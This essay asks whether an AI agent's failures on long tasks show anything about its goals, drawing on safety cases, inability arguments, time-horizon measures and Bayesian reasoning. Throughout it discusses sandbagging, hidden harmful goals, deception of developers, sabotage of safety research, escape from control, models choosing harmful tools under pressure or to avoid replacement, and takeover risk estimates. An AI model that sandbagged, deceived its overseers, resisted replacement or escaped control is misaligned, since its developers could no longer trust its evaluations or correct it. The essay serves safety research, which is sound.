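# Why an AI system's incoherence does not show what its goals are

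## Inability arguments, coherence and goals

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm in question. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that AI developers largely relied on such arguments for the systems of the time, often implicitly. When a model did badly on a test of some dangerous skill, developers took that as a reason to think it safe.

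One version of the inability argument concerns long tasks. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions, may write excellent code for ten minutes but lose track of a project that takes days. If it can't get hundreds of steps right in a row, it can't carry out a harmful plan that requires them. Whether its failures show anything about its goals (roughly, what it would do if it could manage the steps) is a separate and disputed question.

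### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out its evidence and reasons step by step to show that using a system in a stated setting is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In sectors such as energy and petrochemicals, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that approach, because a developer could follow the rules without thinking hard about how the whole system might fail.

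Reviewers of a safety case presume the system unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer has to state an objective, argue that the system meets it, supply the evidence, and specify the setting in which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. A case that holds for a model answering questions on a website doesn't automatically hold for the same model running a company's servers. Critics say safety cases can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

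*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make in a safety case into four kinds, and illustrates them with reasons somebody might be confident that a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Kind of argument | The robber | The AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | is an infant who can't walk yet | couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nobody watching |
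| Control | is in jail | couldn't cause one given the monitoring and restrictions around it |
| Trustworthiness | does not steal | could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | is no threat, according to the head of the security service | is safe, according to an AI adviser with a good claim to be believed |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems grow stronger. Developers have little choice but to leave the top row, since an inability argument fails once the system has the ability. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities high on practicality and on the confidence they can provide, but low on how far they extend to powerful systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably also earn money and copy itself around the internet, an ability such tests are meant to rule out.

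More recent work shows signs of this shift. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with an inability component, the claim that the model doesn't have both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. According to a note beside it, any future version of the case would probably leave that component out.

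Only the trustworthiness row is directly about what the system would choose to do. An inability argument is supposed to hold whatever the system's goals are. Buhl and colleagues describe a system too weak to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". This is an advantage because a developer who can honestly make the argument doesn't need to determine what the system wants.

### How developers build an inability argument

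The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, worked with Goemans and colleagues on a template for inability arguments. The template uses cyberattacks as its example and goes from a threat, to a capability the threat requires, to a test the system fails.

1. The developer picks a threat, consisting of an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In the worked example a person with some technical background but no expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
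2. The developer works out what the attacker would need from the system, and chooses safe tasks to stand in for it. Here these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
3. The developer runs the test. The argument goes through if the system can't lift the non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice.

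The template directs developers to test the easiest threats rather than all of them, on the reasoning that a system too weak to help with an easy attack is very unlikely to help with a hard one.

Inability arguments are weakest where they infer from a failed test that the system can't do the task. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the system to fail even after fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of people doing the task. They also want some reason to think the inability will last for as long as the system is in use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are more pessimistic. They argue that a test can prove a system has a capability but can't prove it lacks one, because a better method might have brought the capability out.

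Their best evidence is what happened with the model GPT-4 Turbo. On one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold. A scaffold is software around a model, such as memory, tools or checking steps, that changes what the model can do without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

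Inability arguments are still useful, but they need a wide margin. We can be much more confident that a model is safe if it can't do the easy version of a task than if it just misses the threshold. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* similarly says that the argument is good for systems with low enough capabilities, and that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger level. One reason is that a stronger system might be sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose).

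### When the missing capability is coherence

In one version of the inability argument, an agent can't carry out a threat because it lacks long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep many actions directed at one end over a long task without losing track or making fatal errors. For example, an agent would have to act reliably for several weeks to quietly sabotage its developer's research, so its failures on long test tasks are taken as evidence that it couldn't. Anthropic (2025) used this reasoning as part of its case that its model Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, citing the model's unreliability on tasks "requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action".

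The premise was a fair description of agents in early 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. *Vending-Bench* (2025) was an attempt to isolate this problem by having an agent run a simulated vending machine business. Every sub-task is very simple, so the difficulty lies mostly in keeping going. Agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

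The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled humans take. METR's evaluators pay professionals to do a set of tasks (mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity), record how long they take, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

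Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March, when leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Any safety argument that relied on the 50-minute figure is long out of date.

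METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can run. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because the last problem doesn't depend on the first. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

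Time horizon is also only a rough proxy for coherence. A model can fail a ten-hour task because it lost track of what it was doing in the sixth hour or because it lacked the knowledge for one step, and both failures count the same.

### Three things people call coherence

The word "incoherent" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a system can be coherent in one sense but not in another.

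Sustained competent execution is the meaning used so far. It's an ability, and developers want more of it because it makes agents useful.

Unity of purpose is separate from competence. Someone who spends thirty years failing to write one novel has great unity of purpose, while a contractor who competently finishes whatever job comes in may have very little across jobs. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that many worries about advanced AI assume a "supercoherent" system, one that narrowly pursues a single wrong goal. He contrasted this with a system whose actions don't serve any consistent goal, and pointed out that humans are often like that because their objectives shift over time and their plans undermine each other.

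Agreement between repeated attempts is a statistical property, and it's the easiest of these to measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times (usually at least 30) and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 (the system makes the same error every time) to 1 (the errors have no consistent direction).

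For example, a clock that is always ten minutes fast and a clock that is ten minutes fast or slow, at random and equally often, both have an average squared error of 100. The first clock's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second clock's average reading is exactly right, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on an online forum, argues roughly that consistent behavior doesn't show that a system has a purpose. A rock would count as extremely coherent on the Anthropic paper's measure, and so would a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. Consistency doesn't show competence either, because a model can fail the same task every time. METR ran GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and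 three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

People sometimes mix up these meanings. Anthropic's blog post about the work of Hägele and colleagues describes incoherence as behaviour that doesn't optimise for any consistent objective. That describes a lack of unified purpose, whereas the researchers measured scatter. The two may well be connected, but that needs an argument.

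### Capability, propensity and goals

Suppose a learner driver stalls the car at every junction and has never broken the speed limit. Nobody could tell from this whether the learner is careful by temperament, because stalling reflects capability, while a habit of speeding is a propensity that the learner may or may not have.

A propensity is what a system tends to do when it is able to, as opposed to what it is able to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws a similar distinction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try", so a model that could do a task but doesn't try still has the capability.

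Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) formalized the distinction in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model of test-taking, more ability never lowers the chance of success on a question. That chance is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

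A propensity, by contrast, can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose the choice is between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A test-taker who is too cautious takes the $10, and one who is too reckless tries for the $500. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two of the S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling, to get a hill-shaped curve that peaks at the right amount of caution.

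They also made their test questions easy, because on a hard question they couldn't have distinguished a propensity from a lack of skill. They tested mild propensities, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Measuring whether a system would sabotage its developer is much harder, and Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that nobody had even a theoretical approach to it.

Here, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations, so far as its abilities allow. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious or feels desire. Because the definition allows for limited abilities, a system can have a goal and repeatedly fail to achieve it. But if a system's behaviour doesn't tend towards any particular outcome, the system has no goal.

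The thesis examined here is that an AI system's incoherence is no evidence of what its goals are. An agent that becomes incoherent over long tasks might have harmful goals, harmless ones or none. If the thesis is right, an inability argument from incoherence can support the claim that a system won't carry out a long harmful plan today, but not claims about what the same system would do with a better scaffold or what a more reliable successor would do with the same goals.

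There are two main objections. One is that a sufficiently incoherent system may have no goals at all, in which case its incoherence is evidence that it has none. The other is that an unreliable system can't hide its goals, so if testers look for dangerous goals and find none, its unreliability is a reason to trust that result.

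## Why failure at long tasks does not separate good goals from bad ones

The reasoning behind the thesis fits in five steps.

1. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second.
2. An agent that lacks long-horizon coherence fails at long projects about equally often whether its goals are harmful or harmless.
3. So its failures leave the probability that it has harmful goals where it was.
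4. The risk from an agent is the chance that it attempts something harmful times the chance that the attempt succeeds, and incoherence mainly lowers the chance of success.
5. So if coherence improves, safety comes to depend on goals that nobody has examined.

Steps 1 and 4 are hard to dispute. Step 2 is an assumption about how agents fail, and in some cases it is false. Step 5 is ambiguous, because the system that ends up coherent may not be the one that people observed failing.

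### Equal failure rates

James Hawthorne states the first step as the "General Law of Likelihood" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. Evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if it is more probable given that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. For an agent that has just failed a long project, this gives:

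odds of harmful goals after the failure = odds before × P(failure | harmful goals) / P(failure | harmless goals)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has harmful goals, and agents of this kind fail at month-long projects 95% of the time whatever their goals are. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 have harmful goals, and 95 of those fail. Of the 900 with harmless goals, 855 fail. Agents with harmful goals therefore account for 95 of the 950 failures, so the probability after a failure is still 10%. It is also 10% after a success, because 5 of the 50 agents that succeed have harmful goals.

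We can learn a lot about what an agent can do from a 95% failure rate, but nothing about its goals if agents with good goals and agents with bad goals fail equally often. How much a failure favors one hypothesis over the other depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two, and here that ratio is 1. It would also be 1 if both kinds of agent failed 5% of the time, or 99.9%. Repeating the project a hundred times doesn't help, because the ratios multiply and their product is still 1.

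Hawthorne notes that the classical school of statistics, associated with Fisher and with Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law. That dispute makes little difference here, because a classical significance test can't distinguish harmful agents from harmless ones either if both produce exactly the same pattern of failures.

The 95% figure is a bigger worry. Some statisticians apply the law only when each hypothesis fixes a precise probability for the result, and "this agent has harmful goals" does not. It covers an agent that wants to steal money, one that wants to spread copies of itself and one that wants to ruin a particular research project. Each might fail at a different rate, so any single figure is an average that depends on how plausible each goal is. The worked example shows what follows if the rates are equal, but it gives no reason to think they are.

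### When the rates differ

Systems with good goals and systems with bad goals fail at different rates whenever a goal helps cause or prevent the failure. An agent with harmful goals might fail on purpose to look weak. A harmless propensity can also cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate people will probably do worse at persuasion tasks. Someone who saw only its score might conclude that it lacked the skill.

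The table keeps the 10% starting probability and varies the failure rates.

| Situation | Harmful agents fail | Harmless agents fail | Chance of harmful goals after a failure | After a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals make no difference | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful agents sometimes fail on purpose | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| The task is harmful and harmless agents refuse it | 95% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |
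| The same harmful task, with much more capable agents | 20% | 100% | 2.2% | 100% |

In the third row, one kind of agent tries to carry out the harmful task and the other refuses. A failure still barely moves the estimate, because the agent that tries nearly always fails. With agents that succeed 80% of the time when they try, the same observation cuts the probability to about 2%. Failure is therefore most informative about goals when the agent is capable, but a developer makes an inability argument from incoherence when the agent is not. For the same reason, it made sense for Romero-Alvarado and colleagues to measure propensities with easy questions.

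The failure rate of harmless agents also limits how much evidence a failure can provide. If harmless agents fail 95% of the time, harmful agents can't fail much more often, so a single failure can raise a 10% estimate that an agent is harmful to at most about 10.5%.

Errors that mostly go in one direction are much more informative. Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts and makes ten errors that affect a certain supplier. If the errors are random, each is equally likely to help or hurt the supplier. Suppose that if the agent has a goal of enriching the supplier, each error has a 90% chance of helping. Nine helpful errors out of ten would then be about 40 times more probable if the agent has that goal, enough to raise the estimated probability that it does from 10% to roughly 82%. Averaging over many attempts makes this kind of bias easier to see, since random errors cancel out.

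The same arithmetic also counts against the thesis. If the ten errors split five and five, the estimate falls below 0.1%. So scattered errors can be strong evidence against a goal, provided that the agent would have acted on that goal in that task. They are no evidence against a goal the agent had no reason to act on there. For example, an agent that wanted to sabotage safety research and had no interest in suppliers would also split its errors evenly. This evidence comes from the pattern of the errors. Inability arguments use overall failure rates, such as 95% of long projects, which don't include that pattern.

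Failing at long tasks is also different from never attempting anything harmful, though people can easily confuse the two. An essay on the website Read the Sequences discusses Earl Warren, a Californian politician who treated the absence of sabotage during the Second World War as a sign that a hidden group of saboteurs was waiting for its moment. Saboteurs might wait, but an absence of sabotage is still more probable if there are no saboteurs, so it is at least weak evidence against their existence. Similarly, suppose a harmful AI agent would have attempted some visible sabotage by now with a probability of 30%, and a harmless one never would. A clean record then lowers the probability that the agent is harmful from 10% to about 7%. This reduction comes from the lack of attempts, so a developer would have to show that the agent had opportunities for sabotage and that somebody would have noticed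 an attempt.

The same training could also affect both a model's goals and its competence. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects capabilities to come increasingly from sources such as reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for completing them. Greenblatt also expects this kind of training to make misalignment more likely. If that's right, a model that becomes incoherent on long projects has probably had less of this training, and its incoherence is some evidence that its goals are better.

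I think this is the best case for an exception, but it doesn't help developers much, because a developer already knows how it trained the model. Once the training is known, the model's failures add little to what the training suggests about its goals. Greenblatt does describe "trustedness evaluations", which are capability tests for judging whether a model could plausibly be working against its developer. These concentrate on specific abilities, such as the ability to reason in ways that people can't read. A model could have enough of that ability to deceive someone within an hour and still be unable to finish a month-long project. (Unreliability might also be indirect evidence if it stops a model from hiding bad goals from testers, but that argument needs the tests as well.)

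### Attempts and successes

The fourth step splits risk into two factors:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

If an agent has a 10% chance of making an attempt, and the attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the risk is one in 10,000. If the agent's goals stay the same but the chance of success rises to 50%, the risk increases 500-fold, to one in 20.

A small improvement in reliability can produce a jump like this. If a plan has 690 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the plan about 0.1% of the time (0.99^690 ≈ 0.001). An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about half the time. Real agents catch and repair some of their mistakes, so their results won't follow this curve exactly, but on long tasks a small change in reliability per step can still make a large difference to the whole.

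The formula gives the chance of success on a single attempt. If that chance is 0.1%, an agent that could make 1,000 independent attempts without anyone noticing would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a low success rate shows that an agent is unable to do a task only if its retries are limited or somebody is likely to notice the failures.

The chance of an attempt and the chance of success can also rise together. An agent that understood its own limits wouldn't try a plan with a 0.1% chance of working, because a failed attempt could expose it. If it waits for better odds, becoming more coherent makes it more likely both to try and to succeed, again with no change in goals, and 500-fold is an underestimate. An agent with poor judgement might try despite the poor odds and give itself away early.

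Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an agenda for AI safety research, similarly assesses the risk of losing control of AI systems by considering both what systems could do to undermine human control and how often and why they do it. It reports that current capabilities are not enough for a loss of control. But it also reports evidence that today's systems use the limited capabilities they have in certain scenarios, for example to avoid replacement, so being too weak to succeed evidently hasn't prevented all attempts.

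In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure willingness separately from ability by giving models simulated tools for dangerous acts they couldn't carry out unaided. These acts covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). In each scenario, the model has an assigned task and two tools that are supposed to complete it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool returns an error every time the model uses it correctly. A series of 12 messages then increases the pressure, for example with shorter deadlines or threats of replacement, and the researchers record whether the model ever calls the harmful tool.

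Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability was only weakly related to its propensity to choose that tool. This supports the assumption in step 2. If more capable models are neither much more nor much less willing to do harm, we can't infer much about a model's willingness from its lack of capability.

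But these figures are not estimates of how often a model would attempt harm in ordinary use, because a scenario counts against the model if it gives in at any of 13 pressure levels, including one with no pressure messages, and the harmful tool is the only one that works. A model that takes a harmful shortcut has shown that it will accept harm to finish its assigned job, but it needn't have a goal of causing harm.

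### The same weights or a new model

A developer can make a model more coherent without changing it, by giving it a better scaffold or running a team of copies that divide the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. GPT-4 Turbo's jump in exploiting buffer overflows came from such a workflow.

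In this case the model's existing goals become decisive. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer's testers will find the best scaffold for any given task. Without a wide margin of safety, the developer has to track progress in scaffolds and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous. Withdrawal only works if the weights have stayed secure, because the developer can't take back a model that anyone can download.

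A study of the model's goals is worth doing here, because much of what it finds should still hold after someone adds a memory, though some of it may not. Sehwag and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the tool's name made the danger obvious, and in 59.3% when the name sounded harmless. The tool did the same thing and came with the same warnings in both cases. If a new label can change a model's behaviour that much, a scaffold with its own instructions and tools could change it too. Singapore AISI similarly warns that evaluation results may depend substantially on scaffolds, tools and memory, and wants evaluators to document the system version and set-up they tested.

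The other way to get a more coherent agent is to train a new model. METR's trend in time horizons mostly reflects this, since it compares successive models. A new model has different weights and may have had quite different training, so its goals may differ too.

Suppose researchers could read today's model perfectly and found that all its goals were harmless. The probability that it has harmful goals would fall from 10% to zero. The probability for its successor would not fall to zero, just as thoroughly vetting one employee does not vet their replacement.

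Good results on earlier models are some evidence about the next one if the training stays similar. Suppose a developer has examined ten models perfectly, found no harmful goals in any of them, and trained an eleventh the same way. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as (times it has happened + 1) / (trials + 2), so the estimated chance that the eleventh model has harmful goals is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The rule starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, so someone with other reasons for confidence could defend a lower number. But it also assumes that the process hasn't changed, and developers change their training to get more capable models.

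An inability argument can go out of date because of a better scaffold or a new model, and the two call for different precautions. If a better scaffold is the likely route, the developer can examine the model it already has. If a new model is the likely route, the developer has to examine that model when it exists, and ideally find out how training produces goals. Today's failures at long tasks are a poor substitute for this work.

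### Why risk rises with capability

Greenblatt gives three reasons to expect misalignment risk to increase as models improve, and only one of them is about attempts succeeding more often.

First, a model that can do a lot of reasoning nobody can read is more likely to develop bad goals, because its developer is less likely to notice them or train them out. Greenblatt is concerned with "egregious" misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Greenblatt also expects future models to rely more on long-horizon reinforcement learning, and perhaps on designs that pass the model's thoughts from step to step in a form other than ordinary language.

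Second, as models become more capable, people will use them more and trust them with more. Today's models mostly work with limited permissions, and humans check their output where mistakes would do serious harm. Greenblatt expects that companies will eventually run powerful models autonomously and at massive scale, because doing so will be very productive. This gives a model with bad goals more and better opportunities to act on them.

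Third, more capable models are better at causing harm when they try. They are more likely to succeed at quietly sabotaging computer security or safety research, and at escaping their developer's control. Taking power from humans would still be difficult after an escape, because the model would have to outcompete them.

These effects multiply. In the earlier example, the chance of success rose 500-fold while the chance of an attempt stayed at 10%. If the successor's training also doubled the chance of an attempt, the risk would be 1,000 times higher, and any increase in opportunities would raise it further.

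Greenblatt makes rough guesses about the total risk, assuming that the developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. Greenblatt expresses the risk as the chance of AI takeover that would be equally bad.

| What the AI systems can do | Greenblatt's guess |
| --- | --- |
| Speed up AI research and development threefold | 0.25% |
| Speed it up tenfold | 5% |
| Only just automate it fully | 25% |

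These numbers don't come from a calculation, and Greenblatt calls them very uncertain. Greenblatt expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5% likely) substantially before the overall risk gets above 3%. In between, a model might well have harmful goals but be too weak, or have too few permissions, to do much about them. An inability argument could then be correct about the current danger without helping anyone foresee the later danger. Greenblatt considers this order of events less likely if models keep reasoning in text that people can follow.

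### Would the unexamined goals be dangerous?

None of this shows that the goals are bad. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual reasons for expecting catastrophe from a misaligned system are too weak. His target is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is roughly that agents with very different final goals will all seek things like survival, resources and power, because those are useful for almost anything. Thorstad separates three claims:

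- **Goal Realization:** there are things, such as power, that would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The second claim doesn't imply the third either, since most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

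A system counts as misaligned even if its goals are only a little wrong. One that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal but is no cause for worry. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that disempowerment seemed worth it. An unexamined goal could be like that, but Thorstad wants an argument that it's likely.

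One such argument starts from goals that generalise badly. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such errors become rarer as systems get more capable and train in more varied environments. In Thorstad's view, greater capability comes with a better grasp of what people want, whereas Greenblatt's first reason is that it gives bad goals more room to develop undetected.

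Much depends on whether a model that understands what people want will also act on it, and Thorstad offers little evidence on this. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and the model declined and gave sensible moral reasons. However, what a model says it would do can be a poor guide to what it does. Sehwag and colleagues found a stark gap between the knowledge of safety policies that models professed and how they behaved. But using a forbidden tool in a simulation to meet a deadline is very far from wanting to disempower humanity, so their results don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

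There is also a mathematical argument for convergence, due to Turner and colleagues (2021). They define the power of a state as how well an agent could expect to do from there on, averaged over the different rewards it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best course of action from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, γ is the weight on future rewards relative to present ones, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for "most" reward functions, where they define "most" by counting the ways to shuffle rewards among states. Shutdown is a state with no further options, so avoiding it is better under most shufflings.

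Thorstad objects that real agents don't get their goals by shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could describe a version of him with those values swapped, and many more bad versions by listing more possible crimes, but this doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, a system that learns its values from reasonably good training isn't a random draw from all possible values. This seems right to me, and it matters for step 5. That nobody has examined a goal is a fact about what people know. Concluding that the goal is probably dangerous also requires some claim about what training tends to produce.

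*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends convergence without counting goals. It responds to the philosopher Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards particular choices, not guarantees. The paper argues that humans who can override an agent are a liability whatever the agent's goal, so it doesn't matter how goals are distributed or whether the agent dislikes anyone. This may well establish that removing the human veto would be useful to the agent. Thorstad could accept that, since many useful things, such as the money in a bank, are not worth what an agent with other values would have to do to get them.

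If Thorstad is right, the 10% in the worked examples is too high for attempts at a global catastrophe. To cancel a 500-fold increase in the chance of success, the chance of an attempt would have to fall from 10% to 0.02%. His arguments might justify a number that small for attempts to disempower humanity. They are much less reassuring about an agent that quietly spoils a few months of its developer's safety research, because an agent could do that without wanting power over the world.

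## Whether an incoherent system has goals at all

The worked examples so far compared agents with harmful goals to agents with harmless ones, but an agent might also have no goals. If an agent without goals is more likely to lose track of what it is doing in a long project, each such failure is some evidence that the agent has no goals.

Suppose that 10% of agents have harmful goals, 80% have harmless goals and 10% have none. Suppose also that agents with either kind of goal fail at month-long projects 95% of the time, and agents without goals always fail. A single failure barely changes the probability that an agent has no goals, but 20 in a row raise it from 10% to about 24%. Harmful goals remain one-eighth as likely as harmless ones.

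Some philosophers would say that this calculation wrongly treats a goal as something inside the agent, separate from the behaviour it causes. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, says that on this kind of view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. On the opposing view, it is more like asking whether they have style. His account also covers desires, and a goal is roughly what a desire is for, so the comparison can be extended to goals. A person can carry a virus for years without symptoms, but it makes little sense to say that someone who never does anything stylishly has a hidden style. If goals are like style, a sufficiently scattered agent has none, and it is a mistake to look for hidden ones.

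To compare these views, suppose an agent controls the sluice gates in a valley that contains a wetland and some farms. Every few days it decides whether the wetland or the farms get the water, and it has chosen the wetland all 20 times. It also starts long projects, such as surveying a new canal or negotiating to buy land, and abandons every one within two weeks. The farmers would like to know whether it wants to turn the whole valley into marsh.

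### Goals as patterns in behaviour

A physicist could predict when an alarm clock will ring by studying its parts. Most people just assume that it works as designed and look at the time it's set for. Dennett describes a third strategy, the intentional stance, which is to treat a thing as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In Dennett's view, if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really has beliefs and desires.

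This looks too generous, because a lectern does exactly what a rational agent would do if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so crediting it with desires doesn't help us predict anything. Crediting the sluice agent with a goal must also help us predict what it does. If its gate has jammed open on the wetland side, the jam explains all 20 choices. But if engineers reroute the channels so that the old gate feeds the farms, and the agent switches to the other gate, we could have predicted the switch by assuming that the agent wanted water in the wetland, but not by assuming that the gate had jammed.

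Dennett thinks these patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. He imagines a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and Martians who can predict every movement of the broker's fingers from physics. The Martians would miss something real if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

But patterns can break down, as when people seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. The intentional stance then yields no stable interpretation of what they believe. A strong realist would say that they have definite beliefs that the stance doesn't reveal. Dennett says there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, just as there may be no right way to draw the wiring diagram of a half-melted amplifier. On his view, if the agent's long projects serve no common end, there may be no fact about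 what it ultimately aims to achieve through them.

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, reaches a similar conclusion from an analogy with measurement. We can assign lengths to things only because "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if a is longer than b, and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. If we also found that c was longer than a, we couldn't give any of the three a length. Davidson argues that a desire likewise gets its content from its place among an agent's other desires, beliefs and intentions. He writes that "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about", so we can call someone mistaken or irrational only if most of what they think and do is coherent.

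For Davidson, coherence is necessary for having desires but not sufficient. The introduction to his essay collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004) explains that he also required a history of interacting with other speakers and a shared world. He thought a computer's program could represent ends without giving anyone grounds to say the computer had those ends. By that standard, even a perfectly coherent machine might have no goals, though it would be just as dangerous as a hostile agent if it reliably did what one would do. Davidson's claim that too much disorder rules out goals is useful here, but it is hard to say how much disorder that takes.

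### How much order a goal requires

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argues that philosophers, including Davidson and Dennett, have set the standard for crediting an agent with beliefs and desires far too high. He compares three conditions that the agent might have to meet.

The ideal condition requires an agent to do everything that, by its own beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. No creature with finite time and memory could do this. Many mathematicians have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, follows from axioms they accept. They haven't been able to work it out, but nobody has concluded from this that they don't accept the axioms.

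We predict what people will do from their desires. Sherlock Holmes makes an opponent think that the house is on fire, knowing that she will want to save a hidden photograph and so reveal where it is. If an agent could have desires without being at all coherent, crediting it with desires would not help us predict what it will do.

That leaves a minimal condition, which requires the agent to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem to serve its desires. Cherniak adds that it must not attempt too many actions that don't serve them. Otherwise, an agent that behaved at random would eventually do enough to count as having any desire we chose to attribute to it.

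The sluice agent easily meets Cherniak's minimal condition. It chose the wetland 20 times in a row, which a coin toss would produce in only about one in a million runs of 20 choices. Its abandoned projects are actions it failed to complete, and the condition allows many such failures.

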